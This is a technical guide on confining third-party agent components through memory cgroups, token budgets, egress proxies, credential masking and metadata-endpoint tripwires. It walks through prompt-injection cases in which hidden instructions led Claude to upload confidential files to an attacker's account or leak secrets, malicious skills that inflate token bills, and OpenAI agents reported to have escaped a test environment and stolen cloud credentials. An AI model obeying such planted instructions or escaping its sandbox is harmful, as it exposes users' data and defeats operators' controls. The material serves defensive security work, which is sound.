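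A single time limit rarely suits all tools. In the coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured, reading or editing a file took under half a second, shell commands averaged 4 to 6 seconds, and handing work to a second agent took about 18 seconds. A limit long enough for a full test suite would let a file reader hang for minutes, so each kind of call needs its own limit.

A local MCP server usually keeps running between calls, so it may continue working after a call times out. The host can restart a local server, but it can only stop waiting for a remote one.

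### Rate limits and the token bucket

Operators often limit calls with a method called a token bucket. Its tokens have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model, the pieces of text that providers bill for, so "credits" is a clearer word. The bucket holds at most *B* credits and gains *r* credits per second. Each call costs some credits, usually one, and the host refuses or delays a call if the bucket holds too few. The balance at any moment is:

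*credits now = min(B, credits after the last call + r × seconds since then)*

Over any period of *T* seconds, a component can spend at most *B + rT* credits.

Suppose a bucket holds 10 credits and gains one every 6 seconds, and each call uses one credit. A search tool that has been idle can make 10 calls at once. The host refuses the eleventh, but the tool can make one more call after 6 seconds, or five if it waits 30 seconds. Legitimate tools often work in short bursts like this, so a bucket suits them better than a rule of one call every 6 seconds.

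In an hour, the tool can make at most 10 + 600 = 610 calls. If each costs 2 cents, that is $12.20. In a day it can make 14,410 calls, for $288.20. A rate limit slows spending but doesn't stop it, so an operator who pays per call also needs a budget, a fixed total that doesn't refill until somebody renews it.

The natural place to enforce both is the host or a gateway, a program that all calls pass through. A limit there covers only the calls that the agent makes to the component. A local server can also open its own connections, which don't pass through the host.

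### How much memory honest work needs

To set a memory limit, an operator needs to know how much memory legitimate work uses. Zheng and colleagues recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real programming problems from GitHub. The agent did 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and repeated 33 of them with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, and the researchers sampled memory and processor use once a second.

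The agent program itself used a steady 185 MB or so of memory, and nearly all the variation came from the commands it started. Running tests or installing packages raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only 1 to 2 seconds. With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time but contained 98.5% of the bursts above 300 MB. The link was weaker with GLM, where tool calls took up 35.8% of the time and contained 67.3% of the bursts.

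The most extreme task, which involved the medical imaging library pydicom, averaged 264 MB of memory but peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average. Across all tasks, peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB. Processor use was low, averaging 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, so a shared machine would run out of memory long before it ran out of processor time.

These numbers make it hard to choose one memory limit for every agent. A server with 128 GB has room for 32 agents if each gets 4 GB, roughly what the pydicom task needs at its peak. Even if all 32 were working on that task, they would use about 8.4 GB on average, or 7% of the memory. With 1 GB each, the server has room for 128 agents, but the kernel kills the pydicom tests every time they reach their peak.

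A limit that suits the start of a task may also be too low by the end. Agents often rerun the same tests, and 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs contained at least three test runs in a row. Some of these loops accumulated up to 502 MB of memory without releasing it. An agent could therefore run out of memory the fifth time it runs a test, even if the first time stayed well within the limit.

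Among its findings on resource demand, the paper also reports a 1.8-fold variation between runs of the same task. This figure is for running time and comes from a single task, which the researchers ran three times, in 402, 222 and 259 seconds. The variation is a reason to set generous time limits, since a five-minute limit would have ended the slowest run. It also suggests that anomaly alerts need to allow for differences between legitimate runs. The case against a fixed memory limit rests instead on the 20-fold range between tasks.

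All the runs used one agent program on one type of work, and sampling once a second can miss shorter spikes. The study also measured whole agents rather than individual third-party components. A small MCP server that does the same job every time is probably much more predictable, and a fixed limit may suit it.

### Limits for each tool call

Because the bursts come from commands, Zheng and colleagues limit each command separately. Their system, AgentCgroup, gives the agent one cgroup and each shell command a smaller one inside it, without changes to the agent program. A wrapper around the shell creates the inner group when the command starts, records the command's peak memory and duration, and removes the group afterwards. A test suite can have a higher limit than a file search, while the outer group caps the total.

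Giving each command its own group also limits the harm when the kernel has to kill something. With one limit for the whole container, the kernel may kill the agent program, which holds the conversation with the model and everything the agent has worked out so far. Zheng and colleagues point out that a restarted agent may take a completely different route through the task. With a group for each command, the kernel can kill only the test run, and the agent sees one failed command.

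AgentCgroup is designed to avoid killing commands altogether. When memory runs short, eBPF programs in the kernel first delay a low-priority command each time it requests more. If that isn't enough, they freeze the command until other work releases some memory.

Zheng and colleagues run these checks in the kernel because they consider ordinary monitoring programs too slow. They write that such a program takes tens of milliseconds to react, by which time the burst has passed. This conflicts with their finding that bursts last 1 to 2 seconds. The speed of memory growth is a better reason to run the checks in the kernel. At the highest rate they saw, 3 GB per second, a command would allocate another 150 MB during a 50-millisecond delay.

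Before running a command, the agent can also estimate whether it will need a lot of memory or a little, and AgentCgroup sets the soft limit to match. If the command fails anyway, the agent gets a message that gives the peak memory use and suggests a smaller job. This is sensible for honest work but offers no protection against a third-party skill, because the skill's instructions can tell the agent to give a high estimate every time. The outer group's limit still applies, and an operator who distrusts a skill should set that limit without relying on the agent's estimates.

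In a small evaluation, Zheng and colleagues replayed three of the recorded memory traces side by side at 50 times their original speed, with one marked as high priority. Together the three needed about 1,233 MB at their peaks. With 1,100 MB available and no AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the two low-priority processes. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. The paper reports this difference of one process as a rise in survival from 66% to 100%. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the slowest 5% of the high-priority trace's memory requests took at least 71 milliseconds without AgentCgroup and at least 50 with it.

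The replay shows that throttling can let benign jobs survive a brief memory shortage. It included no live agent and no hostile component, and the system needs kernel patches that were still under review. Throttling works because the other jobs soon release their memory. A hostile component can keep its memory, and freezing it doesn't free any, so an operator still needs a hard limit that kills any component exceeding it.

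Ordinary cgroups provide much of the benefit without the patches, since they already support a separate group for each command, with a soft and a hard limit. This covers the scripts in a skill, which run through the shell, but not local MCP servers, because a server handles many calls in one long-lived process. Moving that process to a different group for each call wouldn't help, since the memory it already uses still counts toward the old group. A server therefore needs its own group, with one limit high enough for its heaviest call.

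### Tools that inflate an agent's bill

A component can also run up the user's bill for the language model, which cgroups don't measure. The model usually runs on a provider's machines, and the provider charges the user for every token the model reads or writes. A tool that makes the agent take more steps or read more text adds to that bill, even while the tool's own process does almost nothing. Security researchers call this a denial-of-wallet attack.

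Long chains of calls are expensive because the agent normally sends the whole conversation, including earlier tool results, to the model at every step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total input. If the conversation starts with *P* tokens, each tool result adds *T* tokens, and the agent calls the model *N* times, the provider bills for

*N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T*

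input tokens. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 per result, five model calls come to 20,000 tokens and 20 calls to 230,000. Four times as many calls cost more than eleven times as much.

Three groups of researchers measured how much a malicious component can increase an agent's usage. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) installed a malicious skill in a working copy of the OpenClaw agent and tested it with three commercial models, at three strengths each. The skill stretched a simple request into many steps, making the agent's input 2.7 to 16.4 times that of a normal request. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cost at list prices rose from about 2 cents to 29 cents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest version raised the cost from 19 cents to $1.01, and the agent never returned the expected result. Discounts for repeated text would make the real bills lower.

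In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text of MCP servers in a simulator. On average, the six models they tested wrote 66 to 658 times as many tokens per request as with the original servers. In 76% to 96% of cases, the attack worked and the agent still completed the user's task, so a user who checks only the answer would see nothing wrong. The researchers also asked the models to watch their own behaviour and had two safety classifiers read the full record of each run. Each check flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

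Zhang and colleagues tested six attack patterns on six families of models and report the largest factor, 14,293. It is the input for a whole session divided by the input for its first model call, which contained a request of 2 to 10 tokens. The 658 is also measured against a small baseline, a task that normally needs 87 tokens of output. Dong and Lu's factors are lower partly because a normal OpenClaw request already uses between 13,000 and 61,000 tokens. Their factors are the best guide to what a user of such an agent might face.

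In Zhang and colleagues' sessions with a list price, the attacks cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while none of the nine harmless sessions cost more than 2.5 cents. One such attack is an annoyance, but a company that runs thousands of these sessions a day, or leaves an agent working unattended overnight, could lose a lot.

Agents can also run up large bills without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases in which agents spent more than their operators intended, drawn from public reports about 21 agent frameworks. One loop of failed retries can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan searched specifically for such cases, so the collection shows that the problem recurs across independent projects but doesn't provide an estimate of how often it occurs.

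### Which budget stops it

Some common limits don't help much. A maximum length for each model response resets at every step, so a longer chain can use more tokens in total. A rate limit on calls misses slow attacks. In one of Dong and Lu's Gemini runs, the skill multiplied the agent's token use almost ninefold with only six extra tool calls, spread over about a minute. A rate limit with a bucket of 10 credits would have allowed all six.

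A total budget for the task, counting both input and output, does stop the spending if the host checks it before every model call. Zhang and colleagues combine such a budget with limits on the tokens the model reads, how quickly the conversation grows, and the number of tool calls. They replayed 41 recorded attacks against strict, medium and relaxed settings, and the limits cut off every one. Recorded attacks can't adapt, so they also wrote seven sequences designed to stay just below particular limits. With a spending limit of 10 cents, the most expensive sequence cost 10.5 cents, because the host can measure a call's cost only after incurring it.

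The growth limit usually acted first, often after the second model call. A plain cap of 20,000 tokens on what the model reads in one call was nearly as good. It also stopped all six attack patterns and interrupted none of 1,050 harmless test runs, but it let through about 26% of the attacks' cost, compared with 5% for a version of the growth limit. That seems a fair trade for an operator who wants one simple rule.

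These limits don't carry over to other agents. Dong and Lu's normal request to Claude cost 19 cents at list price, so a 10-cent limit could have cut it off even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues' relaxed setting allows 30 tool calls in total, while one of the coding agents in the AgentCgroup study ran the same test 56 times in a row. An operator has to measure how much normal work uses on their own system and set the limits above that.

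It is hard to decide how far above the normal cost to set a limit. A budget of five times the normal cost would have interrupted the attack in only three of Dong and Lu's nine measurements. In the other six, the attack cost between 2.8 and 4.3 times as much as a normal request. Zhou and colleagues found much the same with caps on tokens and calls. The attacks used up most of what the caps allowed and often still succeeded, so the caps limited the loss without revealing that anything was wrong.

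One option is to release the budget in stages. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent attempted 24 long, legitimate tasks. With a fixed limit of 10 cents, it completed 13. When the host instead granted more money each time it verified progress, the agent completed 22, and the budget cut no task short. The result is promising, but it comes from one model and 24 tasks, and the method needs a host that can tell real progress from apparent progress. A patient attacker could presumably keep getting money by doing a little real work with each expensive step.

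Retries need their own limit. If each step gets a new set of retries, a tool that keeps failing can consume resources indefinitely. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole task one shared pool of retries that cannot be reset, and a gateway enforces this limit along with the token budgets. The agent can still recover from ordinary errors, but each retry leaves fewer for the rest of the task.

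A programming error can also make a budget fail. Suppose $1 remains and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees enough for a call that costs 80 cents, and together they spend $1.60. Khan found this error in 11 of the catalogued cases and reproduced it in a test. The unprotected counter overspent in all 30 runs, while a counter that let only one sub-agent check and spend at a time never overspent.

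The host should also set aside money for a call before making it, rather than subtract the cost afterwards. Since it can't know how long the answer will be, it has to reserve a cautious estimate. Khan's simplest estimator reserved four to six times the real cost. Even that can be too little for reasoning models, because providers also bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on answer length doesn't cover. For those models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

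A per-task budget also resets with each new task. OpenClaw can run skills on a schedule, which Dong and Lu list as a risk, although they turned scheduling off for their tests. At their Gemini prices, a request that runs every hour would cost about 46 cents a day normally and $6.87 with the malicious skill, but no single run would cost more than 29 cents. To catch this increase, the operator needs a daily budget for the skill as well as a budget for each task.

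## Restricting outbound connections

To steal a password, a component has to read it and then send it to the attacker, nearly always over the network. Reading is hard to prevent completely because a developer's machine usually has secrets in many places. The malicious code in Zenity's cloned skills searched more than 100 such places. Restricting egress, the network traffic that leaves a sandbox, protects even the secrets an operator has forgotten about.

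Limits on outbound connections don't stop a component from deleting or corrupting files. A component can also get around them if it can edit the user's shell startup file, by adding a command that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access. For this reason, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* treats file and network limits as effective only when used together.

### How a sandbox controls egress

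Claude Code's sandbox and Docker's sandboxes for agents restrict outbound connections in much the same way. Both start by removing every direct route to the network. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to Anthropic's filter. A virtual machine can run without an external network device.

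Blaxel's *Proxy domains* describes a commercial sandbox whose domain filter, by default, covers only tools that follow the proxy settings in their environment variables. The operator has to add a firewall rule to force all traffic through the filter.

The component can then connect to the outside only through a proxy, a program that makes connections on its behalf. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so the component can't change its rules or shut it down. A container with no network can reach the proxy through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Tools that don't support proxies can't connect, even to permitted destinations. In Claude Code's sandbox, these include most database drivers and anything that uses UDP, a protocol common in video calls and games.

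For each connection, the proxy checks the requested hostname against an allowlist of destinations the operator permits. Small differences in how an entry is written change what it allows. According to Docker's *Network policies*, a guide from March 2026, `example.com` covers only that name, while `*.example.com` covers its subdomains but not `example.com` itself. In Claude Code, an entry without a port number permits every port on that host.

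Products also differ in how they handle a destination that isn't on the list. Claude Code normally asks the user, but it has a strict setting that refuses the connection. Docker's *Local policy* offers three starting points: "Open" permits all TCP connections, "Balanced" permits a prepared list that includes package managers and code hosts, and "Locked Down" starts without one.

The names of such settings can mislead. Docker's March guide used "allowlist mode" for a policy that permits everything except listed destinations, the reverse of the usual meaning. The effect of an empty list also varies between products. Blaxel treats it as permission to connect anywhere that isn't explicitly forbidden. In Anthropic's sandbox runtime, an empty list was supposed to block everything, but GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug, fixed in version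 0.0.16, that could let sandboxed code reach the network when the list was empty. The simplest check is to try connecting to an unlisted address from inside the sandbox and see whether it fails.

### Controlling name lookups

Before a program connects to a hostname, it normally looks up the matching numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The query eventually reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner. A component can therefore leak data by putting it in the names it looks up, without connecting to the attacker's server. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw of this kind that hidden instructions could use to make the agent leak secrets such as access keys. Anthropic fixed it in June 2025.

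A sandbox can prevent such leaks by blocking the component from looking up hostnames itself. The component instead gives the hostname to the proxy, which looks it up only after finding it on the allowlist.

The proxy also has to check the address that a permitted name resolves to, because the name's owner can point it at any address. That address could belong to another program on the user's machine or to a cloud metadata endpoint, which may return credentials. Anthropic's proxy refuses to connect to a permitted name if it resolves only to such local addresses. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.284 connected without this check. The current version still skips it when a company's own proxy does the lookup, so the company has to check the address itself.

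### Keeping credentials outside

Many components need a password or access token. Operators often put it in an environment variable, where the component can read it and copy it elsewhere. The proxy can instead hold the credential and add it to outgoing requests.

Suppose a tool needs a token to read issues on GitHub. In Claude Code, the operator can "mask" the token, so that sandboxed commands receive only a placeholder that changes with each session. If the operator names `api.github.com` as the token's only destination, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token in the tool's requests to that host, and any other recipient gets a useless string. If the operator doesn't name a destination, the proxy inserts the real token in requests to every host on the allowlist.

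Another method is to have a separate program outside the sandbox make the authenticated request. Anthropic gives the example of an MCP server that accepts git commands from the agent and forwards them to a program on the host, which adds the credentials. *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories* (Liu, 2026) proposes a gateway between agents and MCP servers that handles authentication, so that secrets never reach the servers.

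Both methods stop a component from stealing the credential, but not from using it. If the GitHub token also permits deleting branches, a malicious tool can delete them without seeing the token. The token therefore needs narrow permissions.

The credentials are also only as safe as the boundary between them and the component. Cowork kept them on the host, outside its virtual machine. According to *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an OECD incident monitor, a flaw in that boundary later exposed SSH keys and cloud credentials on the host.

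### An attack that came through the user

In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, Claude sent out an employee's Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise began with an email that looked like a colleague asking for a small favour and included a prompt ready to paste. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 96% doesn't measure how often phishing works in general, though an attacker needs only one success.

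Because the request came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says that a human contractor would have done the same with that script. A permission prompt would have gone to the employee who had just been deceived, there was no malicious package for a scanner to find, and the theft was too small to reach any resource limit.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in such a case. Either blocking Claude from reading the credentials file or having the proxy refuse the outside address would have stopped this attack, no matter who asked for the transfer or how reasonable the request looked.

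An operator has to set up both the file and network limits carefully. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including the AWS credentials file. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to block, so the operator has to name each one or block the whole home directory. For network access, the default is to ask the user about each new destination. Unlike the strict setting, this default is weak against phishing, because the person who answers may be the person the attacker has fooled.

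Like local MCP servers, Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside this sandbox. The built-in tools follow permission rules instead, so blocking a file in the sandbox settings doesn't stop the file reader from opening it. A permission rule that denies reading the file works better because Claude Code applies it to both the reader and the sandbox.

### Theft through a permitted destination

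Claude Cowork launched in January 2026 with a virtual machine and an egress allowlist. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a theft that did not require escaping the virtual machine or bypassing the allowlist. In the demonstration, a user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, along with a file from the internet that contains hidden instructions. Claude follows the instructions and uploads a loan estimate to Anthropic's own file service, without anyone having to approve any step. The upload uses an access key from the hidden text, so the document ends up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

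Cowork needs `api.anthropic.com`, the address of Anthropic's API, so that address was on the allowlist. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination, not whose account would receive the file.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration with Claude Haiku. In a separate test, the larger Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor describes as more resistant to such instructions, sent customer records out by the same route. Cowork's users therefore couldn't rely on the stronger model to prevent the theft. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so the tests don't show how much harder Opus was to mislead.

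The weakness predated Cowork. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude's online code sandbox and reported it on 25 October 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake. The sandbox's default network setting was called "Package managers only", although it also allowed connections to Anthropic's own API. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

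Anthropic eventually fixed Cowork in a similar way. Each session has its own access token, and a new proxy passes requests to the API only if they carry that token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch something from another address.

This proxy runs inside the virtual machine, an exception to the usual design. Anthropic explains that its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer, whereas the source of a request is clear inside the virtual machine. However, code that took complete control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy, which would be harder if the proxy ran on the host.

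The case also contradicts a claim Anthropic had made about Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts*, that sandboxing ensures even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". Claude Code and Cowork are different products, but both relied on a proxy that checks domains. Such a proxy can prevent data theft only if an attacker cannot receive data at any permitted domain.

### An allowlist as a list of abilities

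Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" rather than a filter on destinations. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rule that permits a domain lets through every request to that domain, whatever the request does.
2. A service at one domain usually has many functions, and some of them store data or make it available to other people.
3. Code in the sandbox can use any function for which it has an account, and an attacker can supply the account.
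4. Permitting the domain therefore gives the code all of these functions, including ones the operator has never heard of.

The argument is strongest for large platforms where anyone can open an account. It is weaker for an operator-owned server that only publishes fixed files, because the server has few functions and an attacker can't open an account on it. "Every function" is also slightly too strong, since a component without the right credentials can't use functions reserved for the operator's staff. In the Cowork case, however, the attacker needed only an ordinary customer account, not the user's credentials.

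Attackers have already written malware that sends data through a commonly permitted service. In May 2026, OX Security's *Malware-Slop* described an npm package called mouse5212-super-formatter that collected files during installation and uploaded them to a GitHub repository. It took them from `/mnt/user-data`, where Claude's online code sandbox keeps a user's files. An operator who permits GitHub's API so that an agent can read bug reports would also have permitted these uploads.

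The package was crude, and its author left a private GitHub token in the code, which let OX Security follow the uploads. People or automated programs downloaded it 676 times, but the researchers saw only about seven uploads and thought most were the author's own tests. The package is therefore good evidence that attackers try this route, though it is little help in estimating how much they steal this way.

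An operator who accepts the argument will check who could receive data through GitHub and whether the component needs the functions that would send it, as well as whether GitHub is a reputable company. Package registries need the same review, since a registry may accept uploads from anyone with an account. Rehberger suspected that other entries on Claude's default list would permit similar thefts, although he didn't demonstrate one.

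Giving each component its own list of allowed destinations also helps. If ten MCP servers share one sandbox, each can reach every destination that any of them needs. An image resizer could then upload photographs to GitHub because another tool reads bug reports there. *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*, a third-party guide, recommends wrapping each MCP server in its own sandbox and listing only the destinations it should reach. The resizer's list would be empty, but most servers need some network access.

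### What finer checks cost

Operators can weaken the argument's first premise by checking what a request does as well as where it goes. Docker's rules for web traffic can specify a request's method (such as whether it reads or writes), path and query parameters. An operator could limit the tool that reads bug reports to read requests for one project's issues. Such a rule would have stopped the npm package from uploading files.

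An account check like the one in Cowork's proxy would reject the token that the package's author left in the code, but it would accept a token belonging to the user. The package first looked for a GitHub token in the environment. If it found the user's token, it could publish the files in a repository under the user's name. Preventing this would still require a check on the path or a token with read-only access.

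Masking credentials doesn't restrict which account a component uses either. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token, but an attacker's own key contains no placeholder and would pass through unchanged. To prevent the use of other accounts, the proxy would have to discard any credentials the component supplies and add the operator's.

All these checks require the proxy to read the request, but most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind `https` addresses. Without decrypting the traffic, the proxy sees only the hostname that the component gives when it connects. Using a technique called domain fronting, the component may be able to give the name of a permitted site and then, inside the encrypted request, ask for a different site hosted by the same provider. The proxy can't compare the two names unless it decrypts the request.

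To inspect traffic, the proxy decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again with its own certificate. The operator has to install that certificate in the sandbox so that programs there trust the proxy. Some programs still reject it because they accept only one particular certificate, which is called certificate pinning. Docker's March guide describes a bypass that lets these programs' traffic through without decryption. The proxy can still check the destination, but it can't inspect the request, add credentials or detect domain fronting.

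Adding credentials also causes problems with services that require signed requests. AWS, for example, requires a signature calculated from the request and the secret key, so a component that has only a placeholder key produces the wrong signature. Anthropic's proxy can calculate a new signature for ordinary requests, but not for streaming uploads or web addresses that already include a signature, so those requests fail.

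Failures like these are a security problem because users look for ways around them. In Claude Code, a user can exclude an incompatible command from the sandbox, and the command then runs with the user's full access. A strict rule that leads someone to exclude a widely used tool may leave them less safe than a looser rule that the tool can work under.

The proxy is also a valuable target because it handles decrypted traffic and may hold all the real credentials. Anthropic reports that the established parts of its sandboxes, such as hypervisors and gVisor, have been dependable, while the part that failed was the allowlist proxy it wrote itself. The bug with empty allowlists was also in its own network code. These failures are a reason to use an existing proxy rather than write a new one. Anthropic lists several, including Envoy, which can add credentials, and mitmproxy, which can decrypt and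 modify web traffic.

A domain rule is usually enough for a server that does one job and accepts no data from strangers. Inspecting traffic is worthwhile mainly for shared platforms such as GitHub or cloud storage, where a component needs one function and an attacker could use another. If inspection breaks the tool, an operator can move the authenticated work to a program outside the sandbox that offers only the needed function, such as listing one project's issues, and remove the platform from the component's allowlist.

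## Tripwires on events that should never happen

When a proxy refuses a connection, the data stays in the sandbox, but the operator may never learn that a component tried to send it. A malicious component can then stay installed and keep trying other routes. A tripwire is a fixed rule that raises an alert on a single event the component has no legitimate reason to cause. For an image resizer that works on two folders, such events include requesting cloud credentials and starting a command shell.

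A tripwire raises an alert when an event that should never happen occurs, but it doesn't stop the event by itself. A block prevents an event, with or without an alert. A ceiling permits an activity up to a maximum, which legitimate components sometimes reach, as the pydicom tests would if memory were limited to 1 GB. An anomaly alert compares a quantity with its usual range, so it needs a record of past behaviour. A tripwire works from the component's first second, but only for events that somebody thought of in advance.

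Operators can often block an event that should never happen and raise an alert on the attempt. A permission manifest like AgentBound's is a good source of rules for this, since a component shouldn't need anything its manifest leaves out. The manifest has to be complete, though, because omitting a capability the component needs can cause false alarms.

### What makes a good tripwire

A tripwire should watch for an event that harmful components cause often and harmless ones almost never cause. Opening a file is unsuitable because nearly every component does it. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, which describes a monitoring service for agents in Google's cloud, includes a rule that seems to have the opposite problem. The rule detects attacks on one flaw in a Linux printing service that most containers don't include, so it should raise few false alarms but will also catch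 very few malicious components.

The share of alerts that are false also depends on how rare malicious components are. And the event has to be one that should never happen in the particular component being monitored, because an event that is suspicious in an image resizer can be routine in a coding agent.

### What a metadata endpoint returns

A program on a cloud machine often needs credentials for other services, such as file storage. To avoid storing passwords on the machine, cloud providers offer a metadata endpoint, an address that programs on the machine can query for them. On AWS and Google Cloud, the usual address is `169.254.169.254`.

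According to Google Cloud's *About VM metadata*, the endpoint returns the machine's properties, its network settings and any values the operator has stored there, without further authorisation. If the operator has attached an account for programs to the machine (a service account in Google Cloud, a role in AWS), the endpoint also returns temporary credentials for it. Any process that can query the endpoint can read everything on it, so Google tells operators to sandbox processes that shouldn't have access.

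An image resizer doesn't need information about the machine it runs on, let alone the machine's credentials. If it queries the endpoint that provides them, credential theft is one of the few plausible explanations.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* shows what an attacker could do with credentials stolen from the endpoint. The researchers built an agent for Vertex AI, Google's AI platform, and gave it a tool that queried the endpoint whenever someone called the agent. The tool obtained credentials for an account that Google creates for such agents and gives broad permissions by default. The researchers used these credentials to read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Because they installed the tool themselves, the test doesn't show how an attacker would get it into an agent.

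After the report, Google documented these accounts more explicitly. It recommends that operators replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. This limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft.

The malware in the poisoned LiteLLM release queried metadata endpoints. So did a group of OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026, when they escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) lists the publicly disclosed steps of the attack. The agents took credentials from metadata endpoints twice, first in OpenAI's own systems and later at Hugging Face.

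### Session tokens and hop limits

The older version of AWS's endpoint answers any plain web request. This is dangerous even if every component is honest, because an attacker may be able to trick a tool that summarises web pages into fetching the endpoint's address. AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* describes the newer version, which adds a session token:

1. The program sends a PUT request, a different type from the GET request that normally fetches a page. It states how long the token should last, from one second to six hours.
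2. The endpoint returns a token that works only on that machine.
3. The program includes the token in every later request. If the operator has made tokens compulsory, the endpoint refuses requests without one.

Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata* describes a simpler check, which requires every metadata request to include a header that marks it as deliberate.

Normally, a tool that only fetches pages can't send a PUT request or add this header, so an attacker who controls only the address it fetches gets no credentials. These checks don't stop a malicious component, which can do both because it runs its own code.

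The hop limit can keep some hostile components from receiving a metadata token. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* defines it as the number of network hops the token response may make, from 1 to 64. With the default limit of 1, the response can reach the machine itself. Containers often sit behind a virtual network that adds a hop, so the response expires before reaching them.

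This protection has gaps. The hop limit applies only to responses that carry a token, and Convox, a cloud application platform, warns that if tokens are optional, a container can still get an answer without sending one. Some suppliers also set a higher limit so that software in containers keeps working. Convox sets it to 3, and according to AWS's *IMDSv2*, Amazon Linux 2023 machines require tokens but have a limit of 2.

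Some containers also have no extra hop. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) tested Amazon's container service with compulsory tokens and a hop limit of 1. The setting worked in only one of the three network modes that give a container any connection:

| Network mode | How the container connects | Could it reach the endpoint? | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bridge` | Through Docker's virtual network | No | The hop limit, or a firewall rule on the machine |
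| `awsvpc` | Through its own network interface | Yes | A setting in Amazon's container agent |
| `host` | Directly through the machine's interface | Yes | A setting that also stops the container from using its own role |

AWS recommends `awsvpc` because it offers more control over network traffic. But AWS's network firewalls, called security groups, can't block the endpoint because requests to it don't pass through them.

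Leaving the endpoint open can expose other containers on the machine. Latacora describes an attack called ECScape, in which a container with few permissions takes the machine's credentials from the endpoint. The container uses them to impersonate Amazon's container agent, and Amazon's control system then sends it the credentials of every container on that machine. If an operator runs ten MCP servers in separate containers on one machine, an attacker who compromises one server could get the credentials of all ten.

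AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* explains how to use the machine's own firewall to block particular user accounts' requests to the endpoint. It suggests allowing only the accounts that need access, so that software installed later is less likely to get access by accident.

The same firewall can also act as a tripwire. Suppose the operator runs third-party servers as ordinary processes under a separate account called `mcp-tools`. On Linux, these two rules first record a request to the endpoint and then refuse it:

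```
iptables -A OUTPUT -d 169.254.169.254 -m owner --uid-owner mcp-tools -j LOG --log-prefix "metadata request: "
iptables -A OUTPUT -d 169.254.169.254 -m owner --uid-owner mcp-tools -j REJECT
```

The first rule only writes to a log, so another program has to turn the entry into an alert. The endpoint's IPv6 address needs its own pair of rules. Containers on Docker's virtual network also need their own pair, because their traffic takes a different path through the firewall.

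### Libraries that query the endpoint automatically

Legitimate software also queries metadata endpoints. The libraries that cloud providers publish for calling their services look for credentials in several places. According to AWS's *IMDS credential provider*, AWS libraries query the endpoint by default if they have no valid credentials, and never if they already have them. Google Cloud's libraries check an environment variable first, then a file in the user's home directory, and finally the metadata server, which Google prefers for production software.

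A tool that reads files from cloud storage may query the endpoint that issues its credentials every time it starts. The query can't serve as a tripwire for such a tool, because a malicious update could request the same credentials in the same way. The operator has to rely on limiting the account's permissions and on detecting unusual use of the credentials afterwards.

A component is harder to judge if it contains a cloud library but doesn't need the cloud. An image resizer might have an optional feature for saving pictures to AWS. If it looks for credentials at startup, it raises a false alarm even though the user never turned the feature on. It may raise several false alarms in a row, because some libraries, such as Google's Python library, retry when they can't reach the metadata server.

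AWS's libraries stop asking the endpoint for credentials if the operator sets the environment variable `AWS_EC2_METADATA_DISABLED` to `true`. A malicious component can ignore the variable, so it provides no isolation. But it improves the tripwire by removing routine requests from the libraries, which makes any remaining request more suspicious. Giving the component valid credentials would also stop the libraries' requests, but the component could then steal those credentials.

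The operator can test a new component by starting it with the endpoint blocked and the variable set. If the component works normally and causes no requests, the operator should respond quickly to any later request. If it causes requests, the operator should find out which library makes them before turning on the alert.

### Google's alert for AI agents

Google's threat detection for AI agents includes an alert called "AI Agent Anomalous Access to Metadata Service". As Google Cloud describes it, the alert uses a fixed rule to detect an agent's attempt to fetch a service-account token from the metadata server, rather than a comparison with past behaviour as the name suggests. Google rates the alert Low severity by default and tells the operator to look for other alerts on the same agent at about the same time, because these might show that the request was malicious rather than a failure to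 follow best practices.

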